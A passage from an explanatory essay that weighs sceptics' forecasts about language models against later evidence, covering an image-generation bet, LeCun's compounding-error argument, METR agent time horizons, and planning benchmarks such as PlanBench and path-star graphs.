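Alexander's post also led to a bet. Image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to include everything a prompt mentioned but mix up how the parts went together. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought fixing it would take "an actual internal world model" and be about as hard as building full AI.

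They agreed to test the best image model available on 1 June 2025 with five prompts, including the astronaut and a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. The model would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

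Three months later Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, a data-labelling company looked at the images and disagreed with him, and he withdrew the claim. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the scores over the whole period:

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
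| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | the data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | the data-labelling company |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's approval |

According to Alexander's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded but complained, fairly, that Alexander had kept announcing and retracting results without consulting him. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won on the terms of the bet but not that models had mastered the general skill of building wholes out of parts. Alexander had himself published a model's failure on a harder prompt, which called for a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key in one picture.

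Alexander won the bet, but probably not in the way he expected. He had predicted that the successor would be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", but OpenAI changed the design. DALL-E 2 made pictures by gradually removing noise from a random image, while GPT-4o is a language model that generates pictures itself, autoregressively. Vitor may have been right that the 2022 design was the problem, but he greatly overestimated how hard it would be to replace.

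### Forecasts that did better

Sceptics have a better record when they predict that models will go on making mistakes. *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (Marcus, 2025) reprints seven predictions about GPT-4 that Marcus published on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before the model came out. He predicted that GPT-4 would still make "shake-your-head stupid errors" that were hard to anticipate, that its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable, and that it wouldn't be fit to give medical advice. "Fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced", he wrote, meaning that the model would confidently make things up. He also predicted that other programs wouldn't be able to rely on its output, and that it wouldn't be a general intelligence or reliably aligned with human values. He expected general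 intelligence to come eventually from systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning.

In November 2025 Marcus wrote that almost all of this remained true of every model up to GPT-5. He was right about fabrication. One of his examples was a chatbot conversation from that week about a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. He was also right about some of the optimists, such as Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

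The prediction about other programs was less accurate. In the same essay, Marcus said that language models still didn't work reliably with external tools, but also that they had come to depend on calculators and Python interpreters. He took this dependence as evidence that a language model is only part of the solution. He may be right, but when a model runs its own Python code, engineers have successfully connected it to another program.

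These forecasts were also much safer than LeCun's. LeCun predicted that no model would ever learn certain things, so a model that reliably answered one kind of question about them would prove him wrong. Marcus predicted that the model would still make stupid errors, which would be true if it made a few, and he didn't say how many he expected. In June 2022 he had offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

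Marcus and Alexander did disagree about what it would take to reach general intelligence. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that the solution would include symbol manipulation at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. He had also offered Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no general intelligence by 2029, and received no reply. Asked what would change his mind, Marcus promised to admit his error on YouTube if a GPT-10 that differed from GPT-3 only in size could read novels, watch films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. Companies have since added a great deal besides size, so even a model that did all this wouldn't meet his condition. Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, later agreed on a bet that is harder to get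 out of. It runs until the end of 2027 at 10:1 odds and covers tasks such as writing a book of Pulitzer quality.

### A sceptic who changed his mind

Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning systems, regarded language models as toys for years. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind". Around 2021, he had thought it obvious that a model trained on next-token prediction could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He had also been fairly certain that this training wouldn't give a model any internal picture of the world, and that this would limit what it could do.

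Carlini advised anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance, as he had, something specific that models can't do, and to admit error if a model does it. He noted that some proposed limits already had counterexamples. OpenAI's o3 had solved visual puzzles from fewer than four examples, despite the claim that models can't learn from a handful. Researchers had also trained models on the games of weak chess players and got stronger players, despite the claim that a model can't do better than its training data. The last limit he could think of was that models can't produce new knowledge.

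That line didn't last long either. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews the predictions she made that January, including one that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months AI had proved dozens of new theorems, and she decided that her prediction had failed, though on a closer look she found the case less clear-cut. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, still expected a fundamental obstacle eventually, though he admitted he had no idea what it would be.

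### Examples and arguments

Pinker wrote in 2022 that even if every new GPT avoided the last one's blunders, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He was right, but his point also weakens the critics' case. In 2020 Marcus had used the blunders as evidence that a model lacked a world model, but they weren't strong evidence of that if fixing them is no evidence that a model has gained one.

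A proper test of his argument would require fixing a class of problems in advance, writing new questions from it for each model and checking whether the error rate stays high. The fifteen prompts were only memorable failures, and later results on them mostly show that critics are bad at guessing which failures will last. "Three plus five" and the pushed table were better tests, because Bender, Koller and LeCun had derived those forecasts from a general claim about what text can teach. Models trained on text got the answers right, so some part of that claim had to be wrong.

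## Do small errors add up until long answers must fail?

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors comes with a formula, which makes it easier to examine than most. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, quotes the version on his slides for a seminar at New York University in September 2025. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

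P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and autoregressive language models "doomed".

Suppose e is 0.001, or one fatal token in a thousand. An answer of 1,000 tokens is then correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens less than 0.01% of the time. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they answer a hard question, and they often get it right. So either their e is far smaller than 0.001 or the formula doesn't describe them.

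Even if the formula does describe language models, it sets no fixed limit on length. Success falls to one half at about 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much with the same chance of success. Getting 10,000-token answers right nine times in ten would take an error rate of about one in 95,000. That is demanding, but the formula doesn't show that training can't achieve it.

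### The two assumptions

The formula assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability at every token, and that the model can't undo them. LeCun admits that independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

where eₖ is the chance of going wrong at token k if everything before it was right. This heads towards zero if the eₖ never drop below some fixed level, but it doesn't have to if they keep falling. If all the eₖ add up to 0.1, for example, success never falls below 90%, however long the answer gets. Something like this could happen when the hard part of a problem is choosing the method and the rest is routine.

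Whether a model can undo an error depends partly on what counts as one. A model can make a false statement in the middle of a chain of thought, then write that it was false and go on to the right answer. If that statement counts as an error, then errors aren't always permanent. If "outside the set of correct answers" means that no continuation could be correct, then errors are permanent by definition, but the false statement isn't one of them.

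Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing the formula against a rival in which models can recover. Suppose that at each step a model is either on track or off track. If it's on track, it goes wrong with probability e, and if it's off track, it repairs the mistake with probability r. Write pₜ for the chance that it's on track after t steps. Then

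pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ)

In the long run this chance settles at a value p that no longer changes, so p = (1 − e)p + r(1 − p). That simplifies to ep = r(1 − p), which means that mistakes and repairs balance, and gives

p = r/(r + e)

If a model starts on track, its probability of being on track approaches this value according to pₜ = r/(r + e) + (e/(r + e))(1 − e − r)ᵗ. Setting r to zero gives LeCun's formula.

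With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, the long-run share of correct states is 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. The model gets close to this share within a hundred steps and stays there, whether the answer takes a thousand steps or a million. Each mistake lasts twenty steps on average, but mistakes are so rare that this slow repair lowers the share only slightly.

This helps only if the final state is all that matters. A run of 10,000 steps would still include about ten detours, and the chance of having none is under 0.01%. Detours are harmless in scratch work or in a program that the model tests and corrects before submitting it, but they do a lot of harm if the model has already sent an email or deleted files.

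Some mistakes are also harder to notice than others. Suppose one mistake in fifty is permanent, perhaps because the model checks its work using the same false belief that caused the mistake. The chance of success then falls to about 80% at 10,000 steps and 13% at 100,000. Success again declines exponentially with the number of steps, but fifty times more slowly than it would if the model repaired nothing.

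### Do models correct themselves?

A model can't erase a token, but each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so it can react to its own mistakes. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tested this by planting a false statement. Given "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", the open model Llama 3 went on to say that this wasn't true and that he runs Facebook. On some other tries it continued with the error. The test was informal, but it shows that r isn't always zero.

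There is better evidence that r has risen. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, runs them as agents that work on a task in many steps and can use tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked at 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating something that hadn't worked, while o1 did so only twice. But o1 gave up too early 16 times, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

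Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn got worse as the task went on.

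To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then checked accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the new addition, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the new step wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong totals rose, and making the models larger didn't remove the effect. So errors aren't independent, and here the dependence makes accuracy worse than LeCun's formula predicts. A likely explanation is that models learn in pretraining that text with mistakes tends to contain more of them.

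Reasoning models didn't have this problem. When Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained. GPT-5 could do more than 1,000 steps of the task in a single reply. Reinforcement learning probably helps because the model practises on its own attempts and is rewarded for reaching the right answer even if it made mistakes along the way. Pretraining gives it much less practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because it mostly continues text that others wrote.

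Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy per step matter more than they appear to on tests of single steps. If errors compound as LeCun says, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy raises the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that success rates in these data fall along a curve shaped like LeCun's, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Across METR's 170 tasks, a curve that assumes a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

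In this model, every agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. It is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. This is probably the best empirical support LeCun's argument has had.

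People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of 0.4% at twelve hours, but their rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that averaging over people of different ability might produce this pattern.

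The fit for AI agents was loose as well. A constant failure rate implies that the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the formula exp(−(t/s)ᵏ) to the success rates, where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and declines during a task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

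*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this conclusion doesn't follow from the data either. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes, 28% of attempts fail in the first ten minutes. Of the attempts that survive to minute 100, only 7% fail in the next ten, because nearly all the survivors are on the easier kind of task. The failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant for each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

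To solve this, Zhao looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a task both succeed exactly as often as one run of a task twice as long. If both succeed more often than that, it suggests that the rate rises during a task, and if less often, that it falls. In METR's data Zhao found no model with clear signs of a falling rate. For all five leading models in the older release the rate seemed to rise, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. But this result disappeared in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. It also depends on assumptions that nobody can check with this data, such as that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. So nobody knows yet whether agents get more or less reliable as a task goes on.

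Another of METR's findings is harder to fit with LeCun's picture of random slips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results. It seems that GPT-5 could do some of the tasks and not others, for reasons other than their length.

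### How long are the tasks now?

Time horizons have grown quickly, as these METR figures show:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

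If Ord's original model were right, an increase in the horizon from one hour to a forty-hour week would mean that the failure rate per minute of human work had fallen about fortyfold. The data can't show how much of this comes from making fewer mistakes and how much from repairing more of them, since both lengthen the horizon, but the distinction makes little difference to LeCun's forecast.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen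 and Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons are also much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

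One reason may be that a model can correct an error only if something shows that it has made one. A crash shows that a program has a fault, but a badly chosen research question may show no sign of trouble for months. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled where there was no clear feedback. In the November 2026 update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Poor judgement at the start could explain that failure just as well as an accumulation of errors.

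### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used methods outside the model to deal with its mistakes. They used the Tower of Hanoi, which Apple researchers had used earlier that year to show reasoning models breaking down. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

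An ordinary program divided the puzzle into single moves. For each move, it gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. It asked repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all the moves without error.

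To see why a few votes are enough, suppose that each reply is right with probability q and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ)

If q is 0.99, using a single reply per move gives about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

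The method needs a task that somebody can split into small steps, and the researchers supplied both the split and the rule for moving. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, and METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Voting also works only if the model's mistakes vary from one reply to the next. If a model tends to give the same wrong answer, as GPT-5 may have done on some of the tasks it always failed, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

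Meyerson's result supports part of LeCun's point. GPT-4.1 mini would almost certainly have failed if it had written out a million moves in one go, and it needed an outside program to avoid that. But splitting a task and counting votes is hardly a major redesign, since the network and its training stayed the same. Miranda argues that if checking and retrying remove the exponential decline, the relevant comparison is between autoregressive models with a verifier and those without one. The same reasoning applies to vote-counting, though it is a weaker kind of check.

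Reasoning models are a more direct answer to LeCun, because they correct themselves within a single stream of tokens. They learned to do this through training, without a change to the autoregressive design, so his premise that autoregressive models can't undo mistakes was false. His algebra is still valid, so any system that makes irreparable mistakes at a steady rate will fail if the task is long enough. This applies equally to the world models LeCun prefers, whose predictions also drift away from reality over many steps, as Sawtell-Rickson points out. But the length at which a system fails depends on e and r, and so far engineers have kept increasing it.

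## Can a system that predicts the next word plan?

LeCun expected long answers to go wrong at some point. Other critics think the problem starts at the first step, because the right choice there can depend on how the answer has to end.

AI researchers define a planning problem as a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which change the list. Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL.

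The classic example is Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Achieving either half of the goal first can block the other. If the hand puts B straight onto C, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. If it moves C out of the way and puts A onto B, it can't lift B without taking A off again. The plan that works is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which takes six actions because each move is a lift and a placement.

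Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The standard verifier, VAL, applies the actions one at a time and confirms that the preconditions hold at each step and that the goal is true at the end. This is an objective test of whether a model's plan works, but it can't rule out that the model produced the plan by remembering a similar one. The suspicion that models do this underlies the best-known argument against language models as planners.

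### The renaming test

The argument comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. Kambhampati compares language models to a giant memory that isn't always accurate, and sees nothing in their training to suggest they can do principled reasoning. In his view, a model asked for a plan does approximate retrieval, meaning it produces something that resembles plans in its training text without working out what each action would do.

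Researchers can test this view by renaming every object and action in a planning problem, so that "unstack" becomes "x7q". The problem stays the same, so a classical planner, which searches through states, does the same work, but a system that relies on resemblance to familiar text should fail.

Kambhampati's group built this into PlanBench, a set of planning tests first released in 2022. Its main part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 actions to solve. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, as of September 2024, the best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. No ordinary model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems with disguised names. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the prompt included the translation back into normal Blocksworld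 terms. This result is good evidence for Kambhampati's view, since GPT-4 could translate the names and solved about a third of the problems in their normal form.

OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 a week earlier. It solved 97.8% of the normal problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the group replaced the names with random strings, in case the older disguise had leaked into the training data, o1 solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero. Retrieval alone can't easily explain that result, but o1 still did much better with familiar names. It also struggled with longer plans, solving 23.6% of 110 larger problems that used normal names and needed at least 20 actions. Given 100 problems with an impossible goal, such as A on B and B on A, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

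### 360 new problems

Later reasoning models did much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared models with winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the competition, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. Many were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model got one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners got 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

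The strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 problems. In the study's May 2026 version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 problems, GPT-5 152 and DeepSeek-R1 93. GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model without the training that produces long chains of thought, solved 20 of the normal problems and none of the scrambled ones, so a much newer model without that training still failed the renaming test.

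One worry is that Gemini might recognise a familiar domain despite the scrambled names and then recall how to solve it. Its chains of thought identified only four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing things around a grid.

| Domain | Task | Best of three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rebuild towers | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
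| Childsnack | serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 | no |
| Floortile | paint a floor pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
| Miconic | run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
| Rovers | coordinate planetary rovers | 34 | 16 | 15 | no |
| Sokoban | push boxes to their places | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 | no |
| Transport | deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |
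| Total | | 253 | 245 | 231 | |

After scrambling, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it didn't. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the second group, so recall of known domains can't account for most of the result.

Planners still lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and by a little in Transport when the names are normal. Gemini beat each planner individually, but running all three planners would have solved at least 253 problems and used far less computing power. A planner typically finishes within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The comparison also counted any valid plan, regardless of length. Planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues.

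Some of the successes also needed less foresight than readers might infer from the numbers. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This method always works, and it lets the model avoid the trap in the three-block example without noticing it. The model still has to get hundreds of moves in the right order, but it can do so by following this procedure.

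### Sliding tiles and pushed boxes

Simpler puzzles gave worse results at around the same time. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. Each model got the same 50 puzzles and no tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% at the first attempt with a prompt that demonstrated a search procedure, and 68% after up to three more attempts with feedback and a hint about the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-mini never got above 8% at the first attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Many attempts ended in an illegal move, which suggests that the models had lost track of the board.

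The researchers then listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved anything, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. Schepanowski and Ling concluded that the models plan badly even with help in tracking the board. But this set-up also made planning harder, because the model had to start afresh at each move, knowing only the current board, the legal moves and its last move. A model that found a good route every time could still keep returning to earlier positions if it switched between routes.

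A year later, Ling returned to sliding puzzles in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026). The study used four-by-four boards whose shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves, and asked models for the whole solution in one reply, again without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded in all 960 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded about 84% of the time, and two weaker models 56% and 60%. The three best models also solved every board that needed 50 or 60 moves.

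The prompt asked for the shortest solution, however, and Astra's solutions were optimal only 27% of the time on the main set. They averaged about 8 unnecessary moves on that set, and about 71 on the boards that needed 50 or 60 moves. Cheng and Ling also tested only boards that had a solution in which every move brought a tile closer to its place. Harder boards require a player to move tiles away from their places first.

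*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used an even simpler puzzle, a straight corridor with one box between the player and the goal, where the player just has to keep walking in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B got steadily worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves. The researchers suspected that the architecture limits how far ahead models can plan. But a corridor offers no choices, so there is hardly anything to plan, and the researchers themselves attributed most of the errors to miscounting the squares. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini could call a classical planner, but it still often failed because it gave the planner a corridor of the wrong length. DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 proper Sokoban problems in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, who described the maps as lists of facts. Monti and colleagues instead drew the maps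 with rows of identical characters. They also cut replies off at 32,768 tokens, a limit the models often hit on long corridors after repeating themselves.

The evidence for a specific weakness in smaller models is better. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. A statistical analysis of the answers suggested two separate abilities. The first, working out whether an action is possible and what it would change, improved with model size and with chains of thought. The second, seeing which facts could ever become true and which must become true in every successful plan, barely improved, even when the prompt asked for it explicitly. This second ability resembles what o1 lacked when it wrote plans for impossible goals. It is unclear whether the largest models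 still lack it, because the study didn't test them.

### Can next-token training teach the first step?

Approximate retrieval is a loose description of how models work. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, makes a more precise argument about what a model can learn from teacher-forcing, the method used in pretraining. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks, those tokens reveal so much of the answer that the model never learns the hard part.

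Their example is a path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead outwards from a central point. Here is a small one with three arms:

- 5 → 7 → 1 → 8
- 5 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 5 → 3 → 6 → 0

The model sees only the nine links, in random order, together with the start (5) and the goal (8). It has to write the path 5, 7, 1, 8. People find this easy if they start at the goal: only 1 leads to 8, only 7 leads to 1, and 7 is next to the start. Training with teacher-forcing splits the task into three predictions:

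| Correct answer so far | Next token | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | three links leave 5, so it has to work back from the goal |
| 5, 7 | 1 | copy the only link that leaves 7 |
| 5, 7, 1 | 8 | copy the only link that leaves 1 |

The model quickly learns to copy links, which lets it predict every token except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The model then learns nothing more from the later tokens, even though they spell out the steps that lead back from the goal. Its only signal for learning to work backwards is whether the first token was right, which gives no credit for partial progress. If each backward step has ten candidate operations and an arm is five links long, only one of 100,000 combinations works, and getting four of the five steps right is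 no better than guessing.

The experiments confirmed this. The researchers trained GPT-2, a smaller transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm at about the rate expected by chance, which would be a third of the time with three arms. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal. The mistake comes at the first step, so accumulating errors don't explain it.

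Two changes to the training helped. The first reversed the answer, so the model writes 8, 1, 7, 5. Every step then has only one possible predecessor, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. The second hid the correct answer and made the model predict all of its tokens at once, which rules out copying. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method wasn't consistent, but treats its successes as more evidence that teacher-forcing causes the failure.

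A chain of thought can also avoid the problem. If the model can write "8 comes from 1, 1 comes from 7" before it answers, the first step is easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this, citing theoretical results that next-token prediction can learn hard tasks of many steps if the training text spells out the steps first. Their argument therefore applies to a model that is trained on bare answers and must answer without any working, but not necessarily to a reasoning model, which can be trained on worked steps and write them out before answering.

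In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model on Blocksworld, which is very close to the path-star task. They compare the table to the centre of a path-star graph and each tower of blocks to an arm. A model that reads a shuffled list of facts has to find the tower containing the block it needs and trace everything above that block. Suppose a block with seven others on top of it has to go onto a block with three on top. The shortest plan moves those ten out of the way and then moves the first block, which takes 22 actions in total.

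Gemini 3 Pro produced optimal plans for some problems in which it had to fetch more than 100 blocks from different towers. The planner LAMA got no further than about 25, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of them within its 60-second limit. Gemini also solved problems rewritten as abstract graphs with no mention of blocks, though it began to fail sooner. It used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, as one would expect if it traced the towers step by step.

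The comparison slightly favors Gemini. Each tower contained only one needed block, so a simple recipe gives the shortest plan, while the planners searched without that recipe and had little time. The study's main discussion describes Gemini's successful plans as strictly optimal, but its own results contradict this, since Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and only 21% optimally. When Bohnet and colleagues put two needed blocks in each tower, Gemini solved about as many problems as before, but only 10% optimally.

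### Choosing the rhyme first

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that their argument extended to writing. An author has to know the backstory that will resolve a conflict before introducing the conflict, but they conjectured that teacher-forced models would invent conflicts at random and then improvise the endings. Rhyming verse poses a smaller version of the problem, because the last word of a line has to fit everything before it.

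Anthropic looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers without a long chain of thought. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model had written a second line ending in "starving rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that internal activity representing "rabbit" was already present before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

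That alone would show only that the model associated "grab it" with "rabbit", so the researchers changed the activity at that point. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" and didn't rhyme. They repeated such insertions with 25 poems, and the model ended on the inserted word 70% of the time. The chosen word therefore shaped the words before it.

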